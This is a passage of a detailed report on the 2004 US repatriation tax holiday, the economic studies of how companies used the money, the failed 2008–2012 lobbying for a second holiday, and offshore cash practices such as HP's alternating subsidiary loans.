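The plain-dollar version of the test gives a lower figure of $0.60, with a standard error of $0.21. The researchers also compared totals without a regression. Companies in the sample that repatriated in 2005 brought home $207 billion more than in 2004 and paid out $139 billion more to shareholders, or $0.67 per dollar. Dharmapala and colleagues put the figure at almost $1 in a 2009 draft, and the published paper gives a range of $0.60 to $0.92. Given the standard errors, the result is less precise than even that range suggests.

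The increase in payouts to shareholders came from companies whose managers had few defenses against a takeover. Payouts at these companies rose by about $1.07 per dollar repatriated, but they did not rise at the quarter of companies with the strongest defenses. Dharmapala and colleagues take this as a sign that companies answerable to their shareholders return cash they cannot use profitably.

Treasury rules barred companies from using the repatriated money for share repurchases, and Dharmapala and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of violations. As Clausing had predicted, a company could use the repatriated money for permitted spending it had already planned, then buy back shares with the domestic cash this freed. Most had plenty of such spending. The average company in the sample, over all years, spent about $1.2 billion a year on US wages and capital projects and repatriated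 $71 million. In February 2005 the Treasury widened the list of permitted uses to include advertising and spending on brand names and trademarks.

Dharmapala and colleagues found no "flypaper effect" among the multinationals, in which money stays where the donor puts it. Such an effect could have made the spending rules work. Economists have often found it in studies of government grants. When a government gives a school district money for textbooks, for example, the district often spends more on textbooks instead of cutting its own textbook budget. In the survey of tax executives by Graham and colleagues, companies reported share buybacks as one of the most common uses of cash freed up by the holiday.

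### Companies that were short of cash

The case for the holiday rested on the claim that companies lacked money for worthwhile projects at home. Dharmapala and colleagues tested this on companies that looked short of funds, using six measures such as lacking an investment-grade credit rating or paying nothing to shareholders. Whichever measure they used, these companies did not raise US capital spending by a statistically significant amount.

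They ran the same test on companies that had lobbied for the holiday. Members of the coalition formed to win the holiday increased US capital spending by an estimated $0.20 per dollar repatriated. The standard error was $0.35, so this could easily be chance, but the coalition was also too small for the test to rule out a large effect. For companies whose political action committees had given money to members of the two tax-writing committees, the estimate was more precise, at $0.06 with a standard error of $0.11.

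Companies also sent money out of the United States while bringing it in. The companies that repatriated $259 billion in 2005 put $104 billion of new capital into their foreign subsidiaries over 2004 and 2005. In ordinary years, parent companies that put new capital into their subsidiaries tended to repatriate less, but in 2005 they repatriated more. Dharmapala and colleagues call this "round tripping".

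Companies used round tripping to turn taxable profits into capital that they could later bring home untaxed. Suppose a subsidiary has $100 million of past profits, all invested in a factory. Its parent sends it $100 million in cash for new shares, and the subsidiary pays the cash back as a dividend. The parent owes up to $5.25 million in tax and otherwise has the cash it started with. But the subsidiary now has $100 million of capital from its parent, which it can generally return later without US tax. The $104 billion that parents sent abroad is an upper limit on round tripping, because some of it must have been ordinary investment. If even half of it was round tripping, about a fifth of the $259 billion brought home was money that the companies had only recently sent abroad. Companies with $104 billion to send abroad were probably not short of cash for projects at home.

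Faulkender and Petersen disagree with much of this. They sort companies into those with little foreign profit taxed at low rates, those that had such profit but left it abroad, and those that repatriated it. The instruments that Dharmapala and colleagues used can identify companies that stood to gain from the holiday, but cannot separate those that used it from similar companies that did not. Faulkender and Petersen liken this approach to testing a medicine by comparing all sick people, treated or not, with healthy people. If companies with lightly taxed foreign profits raised their payouts after 2003 for some other reason, the increase would be wrongly attributed to the holiday.

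To check, they estimated the change in payouts using only companies that had not repatriated. Payouts still rose after 2003 among those with the features that made repatriation likely, and by almost exactly as much as in the full sample. This is strong evidence that the $0.60 to $0.92 estimate is too high. Dharmapala and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by allowing repatriating companies their own time trend, which barely changed their results. But a steady trend cannot account for a jump in payouts, which also occurred at companies that did not use the holiday.

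Faulkender and Petersen then compared companies that repatriated with companies that were equally likely to but did not. They measured how short of funds each company was by the share of years from 2000 to 2003 in which its own cash flow did not cover its investment. On average, repatriating companies did not raise investment significantly. But those whose cash flow had never covered their investment raised it more, by 2.6 percent of assets a year, than those whose cash flow always had. This is a large difference, since the average company in the sample invested 7.2 percent of its assets a year.

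Faulkender and Petersen estimate that companies short of funds invested $61.5 billion of the $78.3 billion they brought home, or 78 percent. These companies were 44 percent of the repatriating companies but brought home only 27 percent of the money. The other companies did not increase their investment. In Kellogg Insight's *Big Tax Breaks Beget Small Investments* (2010), Petersen pointed out that Microsoft was not holding back on US investment for lack of money. Across all repatriating companies, the $61.5 billion comes to about 21 cents for each dollar brought home. Faulkender and Petersen put the increase in payouts to shareholders at no more than 25 percent of the repatriated money, and in some of their tests the increase disappears.

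Faulkender and Petersen's estimate for investment also has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to repatriate, and those with promising projects and little cash had more reason to do so. The researchers reply that this is how the law was supposed to work. That is fair, but some of these companies might have borrowed to pay for the same projects without the holiday, and the estimate would still count those projects as an effect of the holiday.

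The definitions are also generous. A company counts as short of funds if its investment exceeded its cash flow in even one of the four years, which can happen to a healthy company that builds a large plant. Investment includes acquisitions and research, which they could measure only for the whole company, not for its US operations alone. For capital spending they used the US figures in company accounts. Dharmapala and colleagues point out that fewer than half of US multinationals reported those figures in 2005.

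Dharmapala and colleagues' tests of companies short of funds do not settle the matter either. By four of their six measures, the margin of error is wide enough to include an increase in capital spending of 78 cents per dollar brought home. Capital spending also leaves out acquisitions, which Faulkender and Petersen count as investment. Dharmapala and colleagues also found no significant rise in research spending or US wages at these companies.

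Tax executives' own accounts suggest that trapped earnings held back investment at few companies. Dharmapala and colleagues report that in a survey by Graham and colleagues, only 6 percent of companies that used the holiday said they had previously had to give up investments because their earnings were stuck abroad, even though companies that wanted lower taxes had reason to say so. The figure is a share of companies, not of dollars, so it does not rule out real gains at a few of them. Taken with the Faulkender and Petersen results, it suggests that the holiday led to some extra investment at a minority of companies while cutting taxes for all that used it. Neither team found any rise in employment.

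### Acquisitions by the largest companies

Brennan's 2014 paper challenges the payout estimate more directly. He argues that the $0.60 to $0.92 range for 2005 is impossible. In a passage quoted in *Brennan Study Upends Conventional Wisdom on Repatriation*, published by the business coalition ACT, he says that the companies' total payouts that year, from all sources of cash, were too small for more than $0.55 of each repatriated dollar to have gone to shareholders.

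This is hard to reconcile with the totals that Dharmapala and colleagues report. Payouts rose by $139 billion, about 54 cents for each of the $259 billion repatriated, on top of what the companies were already paying out. Brennan's limit probably applies to each company separately. If a company repatriated $30 billion and paid its shareholders $10 billion that year, it can have paid out at most a third of the repatriated money, however much other companies paid out.

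The two sides also weight companies differently. In the $0.92 estimate, a company that repatriated $50 million counts about as much as one that repatriated $10 billion, if the amounts are equally large relative to each company's size. Brennan counts every dollar equally, so 20 companies supply more than half of his result. His approach is better for showing where the money went, while the $0.92 estimate shows how a typical company responded. Dharmapala and colleagues say their findings hold when they leave out the companies that repatriated more than $10 billion, which suggests that the findings do not depend on the largest companies.

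Brennan estimated how each company used the money over the five years after the holiday. The 20 largest repatriators put $0.72 of each dollar into permitted uses, including $0.49 for cash acquisitions, $0.10 for paying down debt and $0.09 for research. They spent another $0.22 on share repurchases and dividends. Smaller companies put $0.59 of each dollar into permitted uses.

These figures depend on his method. An earlier version of the abstract, which William McBride of the Tax Foundation quotes in *Repatriated Foreign Earnings Do Not Mainly Go To Shareholder Payouts*, gave $0.78 for permitted uses, with $0.54 for acquisitions and $0.16 for debt. The method estimates each company separately, so each figure rests on few observations. Some large companies, particularly drug companies, would have bought other companies between 2005 and 2009 without a holiday, so the holiday may not have caused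 any of the $0.49.

Dharmapala and colleagues used growth in property, plant and equipment to detect acquisitions, and found no significant increase. But buying a drug company mostly means buying patents, which this measure leaves out, so their results do not contradict Brennan on this point.

McBride finds it unbelievable that the average company would spend the money mainly on shareholder payouts, because companies must reinvest much of their earnings to survive. This misreads the estimate, which is about an extra dollar on top of the earnings a company was already reinvesting. A company that already has enough money for its projects doesn't need to invest the extra dollar.

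If Brennan is right, supporters of the holiday can fairly say that most of the money went to uses the law allowed. But those uses would not necessarily have created jobs or factories. In a cash acquisition, the buyer pays another company's shareholders for an existing business, so nearly half of the money at the 20 largest repatriators would have gone to the shareholders of other companies. Brennan's $0.09 for research is a better measure of what Congress had hoped for.

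### The fifteen largest repatriators

In October 2011, the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published findings from a survey of 20 large multinationals, including the 15 that repatriated the most under the holiday. Those 15 brought home more than $150 billion, about half of the total.

After repatriating the money, the 15 companies cut their combined US workforce by 20,931 jobs, and their research spending grew slightly more slowly than before. Their spending on stock buybacks rose 16 percent in 2005 and 38 percent in 2006. Annual pay for their top five executives rose 27 percent in 2005 and 30 percent in 2006. Ten of the companies gave senior executives restricted stock worth $1 million or more.

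These figures describe what happened after the holiday but provide little evidence of what would have happened without it. A company can lose jobs because a patent expires or it sells a division, and the 15 companies might have cut more jobs without the money. The staff had no comparison group of similar companies that left their profits abroad. Faulkender and Petersen had one and found that those companies were also raising their payouts, so at least part of the rise in buybacks was probably unrelated to the holiday. The staff did exclude 2008, when the recession would have obscured other influences.

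Executive pay is the hardest of the four to judge. Dharmapala and colleagues estimated almost no effect on chief executives' pay, but pay is so small compared with repatriations that they could have missed a large percentage increase. Brennan (2008) found that executive pay rose at companies with strong management.

The staff also cited the $0.60 to $0.92 estimate as a result for all 840 companies that used the holiday, although the sample included only 261 repatriating companies. The staff's own figures are better evidence against lawmakers' 2004 promises than evidence that the holiday did harm. Members of Congress had forecast more than 500,000 new jobs within two years. If repatriated money had created jobs on that scale, the gains should have been easy to see at the 15 companies that received half of it.

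## The failed campaign for a second holiday, 2008 to 2012

Companies could claim the 2004 holiday as late as 2006, and by January 2008 some were asking for another. According to *Repatriation Measure Unlikely to Stimulate the U.S. Economy or Boost U.S. Investment* (Aron-Dine, 2008), Senator John Ensign of Nevada planned to propose one, at a rate of about 5 percent, when the Senate Finance Committee met on January 30 to consider a stimulus bill. The same day, a group of trade associations and companies asked Congress to consider his proposal. *Companies, Trade Associations Ask Congress to Consider Ensign Repatriation Proposal* (Tax Notes, 2008) lists the signatories, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company that had brought home $9 billion under the first holiday.

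The recession gave supporters a new argument, that companies could not borrow. In November 2008 the economist Allen Sinai produced a study for a business group, the American Council for Capital Formation, on the economic benefits of a holiday, and updated it in December (Sinai 2008, *Study Update Expands on Benefits of Temporary Repatriation of Foreign Earnings*). Two months later the proposal reached the Senate floor.

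### The 2009 amendment

Ensign and Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, offered the holiday as an amendment to President Obama's economic stimulus bill. The amendment would have let companies repatriate profits at 5.25 percent in either 2009 or 2010. According to the sponsors' press release, *Senate Defeats Boxer Ensign Repatriation Amendment* (Vote Smart), companies could have spent the money only on listed purposes such as hiring, research and clean energy, and only on top of their current spending. Each company would also have had to undergo an audit within two years.

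The rule about current spending was meant to address fungibility, which had undermined the 2004 spending rules. It would have been only a partial fix, because a growing company usually spends more each year anyway and could have counted that growth as new spending.

Because the amendment would have added to the deficit, its supporters needed three-fifths of the Senate to waive a budget rule. The Joint Committee on Taxation had estimated in early 2009 that a holiday like the first would cost $28.6 billion over about ten years. On February 3 the motion to waive the rule failed 42 to 55, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* (2009). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later misreported the result as 52 to 44.

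Republicans cast 33 of the 42 votes for the motion. Seven Republicans voted against it, including Charles Grassley, who had praised the 2004 law for bringing foreign earnings home to create jobs. Democrats Kay Hagan and Charles Schumer also voted no, though both were promoting a holiday by late 2011.

### The Win America Campaign

The next push was better organized. In March 2011 a coalition called the Win America Campaign hired lobbyists to work only on repatriation. Capitol Counsel, one of the firms it hired, listed twelve companies behind the coalition in its *Lobbying Registration* (2011). Ten were technology companies: Adobe, Apple, CA Technologies, Cisco, Cognizant, EMC, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm. The other two were Pfizer and the power company Duke Energy.

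Several of the coalition's lobbyists had worked for members of Congress they now had to persuade. Jim McCrery had been the senior Republican on the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax bills. Dena Battle had worked for Dave Camp, the committee's chairman at the time, and Jeffrey Forbes had been chief of staff to Max Baucus, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. Drew Goesl had been chief of staff to Representative Mike Ross, who co-sponsored the House bill.

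The coalition's own lobbyists were a small part of the effort. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, counted eight of them, while Bloomberg found more than 160 people lobbying for a holiday, including at least 60 who had worked for a sitting member of Congress (Treasury & Risk).

The coalition spent $760,000 in just over a year, Bloomberg reported in another article carried by Treasury & Risk. That figure covers only spending in the coalition's name. Member companies also had their own lobbyists and reported that spending separately. Lobbying disclosures list total spending and the issues lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each issue, so nobody can calculate what companies spent on repatriation.

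The Center for Public Integrity found that 58 companies and organizations listed repatriation among their lobbying issues in the first nine months of 2011 and spent at least $71.2 million on all their lobbying. Pfizer spent $7.3 million of that. If a tenth of the total went to repatriation, as the Center assumed, that would be more than $7 million, nearly 20 times what the coalition itself spent in those months. Some companies may also have lobbied for a holiday but reported the issue only as "taxes".

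Companies connected with the coalition also gave money to the bills' supporters. In a second analysis, the Center for Public Integrity found that 68 of the 80 sponsors at that point had received a total of more than $940,000 from these companies since the start of 2009. The largest recipients included Anna Eshoo ($64,000) and Zoe Lofgren ($53,000), House Democrats who represented parts of Silicon Valley.

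These donations are weak evidence that companies bought support. The same companies gave at least $9.3 million to congressional candidates overall, and the sponsors, who made up 15 percent of Congress, received about 11 percent of it. Eshoo and Lofgren would probably have received donations from technology companies even without a repatriation bill. A spokeswoman for the coalition said it did not coordinate its members' donations.

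### The 2011 bills

Representatives Kevin Brady, a Texas Republican, and Jim Matheson, a Utah Democrat, introduced the main House bill on May 11, 2011. Their press release, *How to Add up to $1 Trillion to our Economy* (Vote Smart, 2011), described $1 trillion of profits as "stranded" overseas. Hagan and John McCain introduced a Senate version on October 6.

| Proposal | Top tax rate | Main conditions |
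|---|---|---|
| 2004 law | 5.25% | A plan to spend the money on permitted uses |
| 2009 amendment | 5.25% | Permitted uses, on top of current spending, with an audit |
| House bill, 2011 | 5.25% | $25,000 added to taxable income for each job cut |
| Senate bill, 2011 | 8.75%, or as low as 5.25% for companies that raised their payroll | $75,000 added to taxable income for each job cut |

Both 2011 bills would have replaced the rule that companies invest repatriated money in the United States with a penalty for cutting jobs. Companies could then have spent the money openly on buybacks. The bills would also have removed the cap based on indefinitely reinvested earnings, so a company could have brought home all its accumulated foreign earnings at the reduced rate.

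The U.S. House of Representatives' *Freedom to Invest Act of 2011* would have added $25,000 to a company's taxable income for each full-time US job it lost. The bill would have measured losses by comparing the company's average number of full-time US workers in the two years after it first repatriated money with the average in the two years before. At a 35 percent tax rate, the penalty would have been $8,750 per job.

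The House and Senate penalties for cutting jobs might have mattered little to a large company. Pfizer brought home $35.5 billion under the 2004 holiday and cut 11,748 US jobs between 2004 and 2007. If all those cuts had counted, the House penalty would have cost it about $103 million and the Senate penalty about $308 million. If Pfizer would normally have owed 20 cents of repatriation tax per dollar, the holiday saved it about $6 billion.

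The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Earnings Reinvestment Act* (2011) also offered a reward for raising payroll. Every company could deduct 75 percent of its repatriated dividends, which gives the 8.75 percent rate. The next year it could deduct up to another 10 percent, depending on how much its US payroll had grown since 2010:

Extra deduction = 10% × (payroll growth since 2010 ÷ 10%), up to a maximum of 10%

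A company whose payroll grew by 5 percent would have paid 7 percent tax, and one whose payroll grew by 10 percent would have paid 5.25 percent. But the bill measured payroll in dollars, so ordinary pay raises counted. If a company had used the holiday in 2012, its payroll would have been measured in 2013. With 3 percent raises every year and no new workers, that payroll would have been 9.3 percent above the 2010 level, enough to bring the company's tax rate close to 5.25 percent.

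The House bill eventually had 110 sponsors, about a quarter of the House, including 15 Democrats (LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*). The Senate bill had only 12 (BillTrack50). Neither bill got out of committee.

### The $78.7 billion revenue score

In April 2011, before Brady introduced his bill, the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that repeating the 2004 holiday would cost $78.7 billion through 2021. Thomas Barthold, its chief of staff, explained the estimate in a letter to Representative Lloyd Doggett, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reproduced in its report.

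The committee expected the holiday to raise $25.5 billion in its first three years, as companies rushed to bring money home, and then to lose about $12 billion to $14 billion a year.

Some companies would have repatriated profits in 2011 and 2012 anyway, and the holiday would simply cut their tax. This was the smallest effect.

Other companies would bring profits home earlier than they had planned. Barthold used a $100 dividend as an example. After foreign tax credits and other adjustments, the company would pay about $4 of US tax on it under the holiday. Whether the Treasury gained or lost depended on what the company would otherwise have done with the money:

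| Without a holiday, the $100 would have | US tax without a holiday | US tax with a holiday | Gain or loss to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed abroad beyond 2021 | $0 | $4 | +$4 |
| Come home in 2013 | $25 | $4 | –$21 |

The Treasury would therefore need more than five dollars of new repatriations to offset the tax lost on each dollar that would have come home anyway, but the committee expected only two and a half. It projected that companies would repatriate about $700 billion, including $200 billion that would have come home by 2021 without a holiday. At the tax rates in Barthold's example, the Treasury would gain $20 billion on the other $500 billion and lose $42 billion on the $200 billion, a net loss of $22 billion.

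That leaves about $57 billion of the cost. Most of it probably came from Barthold's remaining reason, that a second holiday would change where companies put future investments and profits. A company that expects to pay full US tax when it brings foreign profits home has some reason to earn them in the United States instead. He wrote that a second holiday within seven years would suggest that holidays were becoming "a periodic, if not a permanent, feature" of the tax code. Companies would then have less to lose by shifting profits abroad.

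The committee did not publish a breakdown, so the $57 billion is a rough figure. But even if the $200 billion would have been taxed at the full 35 percent, early repatriation would explain only a little over half of the $78.7 billion by the same calculation.

### Why the cost was so much higher than in 2004

Much more money was involved by 2011, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

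| Estimate | Projected repatriations | Would have come home anyway | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 holiday, 5.25% rate | $235 billion | $100 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 2011 repeat, 5.25% rate | $700 billion | $200 billion | $78.7 billion |
| 2011 alternative, 10.5% rate | $325 billion | $125 billion | $41.7 billion |

Projected repatriations tripled, which by itself would have raised the cost to about $10 billion. The share that would have come home without a holiday fell from 43 to 29 percent, but the committee seems to have expected that money to owe more tax per dollar than in 2004. The $100 billion in the 2004 estimate would probably have yielded less than $16 billion in normal tax, while the $200 billion in the later estimate would have yielded $50 billion at the rate in Barthold's example. The expectation of further holidays probably explains much of the remaining increase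 in cost, since in 2004 Congress could still plausibly promise that the holiday would happen only once.

Barthold also explained why the cost had risen from $28.6 billion in two years. Companies had declared far more of their foreign profits indefinitely reinvested. Among 75 large companies, these earnings grew from about $250 billion in 2005 to more than $700 billion in 2010. The committee expected higher profits because the economy was recovering. It also had new evidence that companies would sometimes bring money home at the full tax rate if they needed it.

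In 2009, the year the Senate rejected the Boxer-Ensign amendment, Pfizer bought the drug company Wyeth and decided to repatriate $34 billion that the two companies had previously said would stay abroad. Barthold estimated the tax expense at roughly $6.8 billion, assuming that the 20.3 percent rate Wyeth had disclosed for its own foreign earnings applied to the whole amount. At the holiday rate, the tax could not have exceeded $1.8 billion.

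The companies had told their auditors that they did not need the money at home, which weakened their case for a holiday. If that was true, a holiday was unlikely to lead to much investment. Otherwise, they would have to bring some of the money home at the full rate, and the government would lose that tax by granting a holiday.

### How supporters replied

Supporters argued that the first holiday had raised revenue. Senator Arlen Specter said in 2009 that it had brought in $18 billion on earnings that would otherwise have stayed abroad, and Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, gave nearly the same figure. In his letter, Barthold put the tax at somewhat less than 4 percent of the qualifying dividends, or less than $12.5 billion. Specter also did not account for the $100 billion that the committee had expected companies to bring back without the holiday.

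The main dispute was over how much money would come home without a holiday. A holiday would have raised about $28 billion if all $700 billion in the 2011 estimate would otherwise have stayed abroad and the holiday had no effect on companies' later decisions. The committee had good reason to think some of the money would come home anyway. Companies were already repatriating between $50 billion and $100 billion in ordinary years, so $200 billion of the eligible profits over a decade was a reasonable estimate. The committee's view of how a holiday would affect later decisions is much harder to check, because it rested on a judgment about what companies would come to expect.

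Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, defended the holiday as a stimulus in a paper for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a member of the coalition. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he conceded that the 2004 law had poor safeguards but argued that every use of the money would stimulate the economy to some degree. He argued that shareholders who received dividends or sold their shares would spend or invest the proceeds, so it did not matter much whether companies themselves hired anyone.

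Laura Tyson, who had been President Clinton's chief economic adviser, quantified this argument in a paper with two colleagues. They estimated that companies would use 26 percent of the repatriated money for hiring and investment and pay the other 74 percent to shareholders, who would spend 25 to 40 cents of each dollar. These figures imply 45 to 56 cents of new spending for each dollar repatriated. Tyson and her colleagues predicted between 1.3 million and 2.5 million jobs. Tyson was a director of Kodak, a coalition member, and Google's executive chairman chaired the board of the New America Foundation, which published the paper.

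The weak part of this estimate is the spending by shareholders, who already owned the foreign cash through their shares. When a company pays out $1, its shares are worth about $1 less, so shareholders are no richer, apart from the tax saved. J.D. Foster made this point in the Heritage Foundation's *Repatriation Tax Holiday Not a Stimulus* (2011), adding that shareholders who wanted cash could already have sold shares. Barthold noted that an investor who sold shares back to one company might hold on to shares in another that he would otherwise have sold. Some people spend more when they receive a dividend, but 25 to 40 cents per dollar looks high for a payment that mostly turns shares into cash.

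### The opposing coalition

The holiday's opponents agreed that it would create few jobs, but they had different reasons for objecting to it.

The Senate investigators based their case against a second holiday on what companies did after 2004. They also argued that a holiday was unfair to businesses that operated only in the United States, because their multinational competitors would pay less tax. Their report included a letter to Congress from twelve small business groups that opposed a second holiday. The investigators also argued that US companies already held about $2 trillion in cash at home, so a shortage of money was not keeping them from hiring.

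The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group, was more concerned about tax avoidance. It argued that a second holiday would reward companies that had moved profits to tax havens and encourage others to do the same. It also objected to proposals to spend the proceeds on public works, including one promoted by Schumer and Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, to fund an infrastructure bank. Under the Joint Committee's estimate, the holiday would have raised money for three years, then lost the Treasury about four times as much over the following eight.

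The Heritage Foundation is a conservative group that usually supports tax cuts, but Foster objected that this one would apply only to profits companies had already earned and would not make future investment more attractive. He compared companies to a shopper who is handed $100 in a store that sells nothing he wants. Foster preferred permanent changes to the rules that had made companies keep profits abroad.

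Grover Norquist, the head of Americans for Tax Reform, defended the holiday against Heritage by asking what was wrong with increasing shareholder value. But he conceded that Heritage was probably right about jobs, since companies already had trillions of dollars in cash and could borrow very cheaply.

Some multinationals were also opposed. In May 2011 the chief financial officers of Caterpillar, Kimberly-Clark, United Technologies and Zimmer urged the Ways and Means Committee to drop the idea, arguing that a holiday could give tax reform a bad name.

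### Why the campaign failed

By October 2011 Schumer and Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, were both pushing for a holiday, and lobbyists were trying to make it look inevitable. But the leaders who controlled what reached a vote had not joined them, Newmyer (2011) reported in *Tax repatriation talks heat up but key support is missing*. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, and John Boehner, the House Speaker, said little. Baucus was an outspoken critic of the 2004 holiday, the White House was hostile, and none of the Senate bill's sponsors sat on the Finance Committee. Hiring former aides to Baucus and Camp had not won over either chairman.

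The cost was a serious obstacle. In 2004 the repeal of the export tax break had easily covered the cost of the holiday. In 2011 supporters had to find $78.7 billion to cover a new one while Congress was trying to cut the deficit. Michael Mundaca, who had been the Treasury's top tax official until that summer, expected the bills to fail for this reason.

The results of the first holiday made the cost of a second harder to justify. Members who voted for a holiday in 2004 could say they expected it to create jobs. By 2011 they had evidence that it mostly had not, and even sympathetic economists had stopped promising that companies would hire many people directly. The big labor unions would not support a second holiday even when Schumer tied it to construction projects. But 110 House members still sponsored the House bill, so the first holiday's record cannot have been decisive by itself.

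The larger problem was that the chairmen of the tax committees wanted the same money for a broader reform. On October 25 Camp proposed ending most US tax on future foreign profits. Companies would also have had to pay, over eight years, a tax on their existing foreign earnings at 5.25 percent, the rate the coalition wanted, whether or not they brought the money home. The tax would have raised up to $73 billion from the $1.4 trillion that companies were thought to hold abroad, to help pay for lower taxes elsewhere. A voluntary holiday would have used up some of this money and given companies less reason to support a full reform.

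Much of the $78.7 billion cost came from adding a holiday to a system that otherwise continued to tax repatriated profits. Barthold had written in his letter that a one-time tax on past earnings would probably have a different revenue estimate as part of a broader reform.

The coalition had one more chance at the end of 2011, when Congress was extending a popular payroll tax cut. Members badly wanted to pass the bill, as they had the export tax repeal in 2004. Brady and others tried to add the holiday, but House Republican leaders left it out. In March 2012 Win America ended its contracts with two of its three lobbying firms, and a Cisco spokeswoman said that the coalition had "temporarily suspended" its lobbying. A lobbyist who had worked on the campaign told Bloomberg that it met resistance partly because members of Congress saw the offshore money as a way to finance tax reform. By then,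 the 70 companies with the most money abroad held $1.2 trillion there, 18.4 percent more than a year earlier.

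## How firms used offshore money without bringing it home

While the Win America Campaign was telling Congress that profits were stranded overseas, Senate investigators asked 27 large multinationals where they kept their foreign earnings. The companies had accumulated $538 billion and held 46 percent of it, about $250 billion, in US bank accounts and US investments. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigating subcommittee, published the results in a December 2011 press release, *New Data Show Corporate Offshore Funds Not "Trapped" Abroad*.

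### Offshore money in US banks

The companies had broken no rule. Under section 956 of the tax code, if a foreign subsidiary put untaxed profits into certain kinds of "United States property", its parent owed tax as if it had received a dividend. Such property included loans to the parent, but not US government bonds, bank deposits, or the shares and bonds of unrelated US companies.

A drug company's Irish subsidiary could therefore deposit its $80 in a New York bank, which could lend the money to a builder in New Jersey. The subsidiary could also buy Treasury bonds and help finance the federal deficit. If Congress had granted a second holiday, repatriating this money might have meant moving it between accounts at the same bank.

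Levin was right that much of the money was already in the US economy, which weakens the claim that a holiday would add the whole sum to it. But he also concluded that the funds were not trapped, even though the parent could not spend its subsidiary's deposit. A parent with a good project and no other cash could benefit from the deposit only if the bank was willing to lend to it.

The 46 percent figure comes from the investigators' survey of 27 companies with large offshore funds, so it does not apply to the whole stockpile. Together, these companies held about two-fifths of the $1.3 trillion that Credit Suisse estimated for all large companies. A later subcommittee memorandum cited a separate academic estimate that cash held anywhere in the world made up 42 percent of indefinitely reinvested earnings. Either the 27 companies had unusually large amounts of cash, or the 46 percent covers only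 their cash and securities, not factories.

Companies differed in how they held their offshore profits, so an average doesn't describe all of them. Apple's foreign subsidiaries had $102.3 billion in cash and securities in March 2013, mostly in dollar assets, according to Chicago Booth's *Borrowing for Buybacks Not Unusual*. Some of those assets could have been foreign, since foreign companies also issue dollar bonds. A manufacturer that had spent its foreign profits on plants abroad had little left to put in a US bank.

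### Hewlett-Packard's alternating loans

The computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) earned about 65 percent of its revenue abroad. In 2009 it had $12.5 billion of cash in foreign subsidiaries but only $0.8 billion in the United States, where it needed more. It covered much of the shortfall with short-term loans from the subsidiaries, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Microsoft and HP Practices Make Case for Offshore Tax Reform* (2012).

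Section 956 normally taxed a foreign subsidiary's loans to its US parent, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allowed exceptions. A loan escaped the tax if the parent repaid it within 30 days and the subsidiary's loans to the parent were outstanding for less than 60 days in total that year. International Tax Review's *What the US Senate heard about offshore profit shifting* traces this rule to IRS guidance from 1988 and 2007. A longer loan also escaped the tax if the parent repaid it before the subsidiary's fiscal quarter ended, because the IRS counted only loans outstanding at the end of the quarter. The IRS applied these tests to each subsidiary separately.

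A company with two lending subsidiaries could therefore borrow from one while the other's quarter was ending. HP used a Belgian subsidiary that acted as an internal bank, taking deposits from its other foreign businesses, and a Cayman Islands company with no operations and $6.65 billion in cash. From January 2008 they lent to the US parent in turn:

| Lender | Loan periods each year |
|---|---|
| Cayman subsidiary | January 2 to February 17, April 2 to May 17, July 2 to August 17, October 2 to November 17 |
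| Belgian subsidiary | February 17 to April 2, May 17 to July 2, August 17 to October 2, November 17 to January 2 |

Neither subsidiary had a loan to the parent outstanding at the end of its own fiscal quarter, but the parent could have a loan from one or the other every day of the year. According to HP's 2011 audit papers, each loan could be as large as $3.2 billion.

The parent could spend the loans on anything, and it used them for payroll and share repurchases. The subsidiary lent its cash for about 45 days at market interest rates, and the interest stayed within HP. The Treasury collected no repatriation tax, which could have been as much as $1.1 billion on a $3.2 billion dividend. The arrangement mainly required administrative work from HP, which had to keep the two pools of cash separate and repay each loan on schedule. HP also risked the IRS treating the series as one long loan.

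That risk depended on whether the loans were independent. Under its anti-abuse rules, the IRS asked whether a company relied on a loan from one subsidiary to repay the other. HP's tax director, Lester Ezrati, told the subcommittee that the loans complied with the law and that the IRS had reviewed them without objecting in its latest completed audit. HP's auditor, Ernst & Young, agreed. But in a 2009 presentation, HP staff had written that "essentially all of the repatriation strategies are ultimately funded by" the Belgian subsidiary, which suggests that the two lenders were less separate than HP claimed.

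HP and the subcommittee also disagreed about how much the loans mattered. Ezrati put the average balance over two fiscal years at $1.6 billion, according to the hearing record, *Offshore Profit Shifting and the U.S. Tax Code* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2012). HP's commercial paper (short-term debt sold to investors) averaged $1.9 billion, and HP had also issued $16.6 billion of long-term US debt. The subcommittee's staff wrote that HP had borrowed between $6 billion and $9 billion in fiscal 2010, with loans outstanding every day of the first three quarters. If HP had owed at least $6 billion throughout those nine months, its average over any two years that included them would be at least $2.25 billion, more than Ezrati's figure. Either the staff added up successive loans, or Ezrati's two years left out much of 2010.

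An internal HP presentation from October 2008 supports the staff's view that the loans were important, describing them as "the most important source of U.S. liquidity for repurchases and acquisitions". HP had $29.1 billion of untaxed foreign earnings, according to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft Avoided Billions in Taxes* (2012). Its US cash forecast for 2010 was $0.4 billion, so it could meet the accounting rule's requirement for adequate cash at home only by counting on loans from investors or its own subsidiaries.

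HP may not have been typical. According to Accounting Today's *Senate Probes Offshore Profit Shifting by Microsoft and HP*, Microsoft told the same hearing that it had made very limited use of the short-term loan exception. The IRS also accepted some of this borrowing. An Ernst & Young partner testified that the agency had temporarily relaxed the limits during the credit crisis so that companies could get cash from their subsidiaries without triggering the tax.

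### Apple's bond sale

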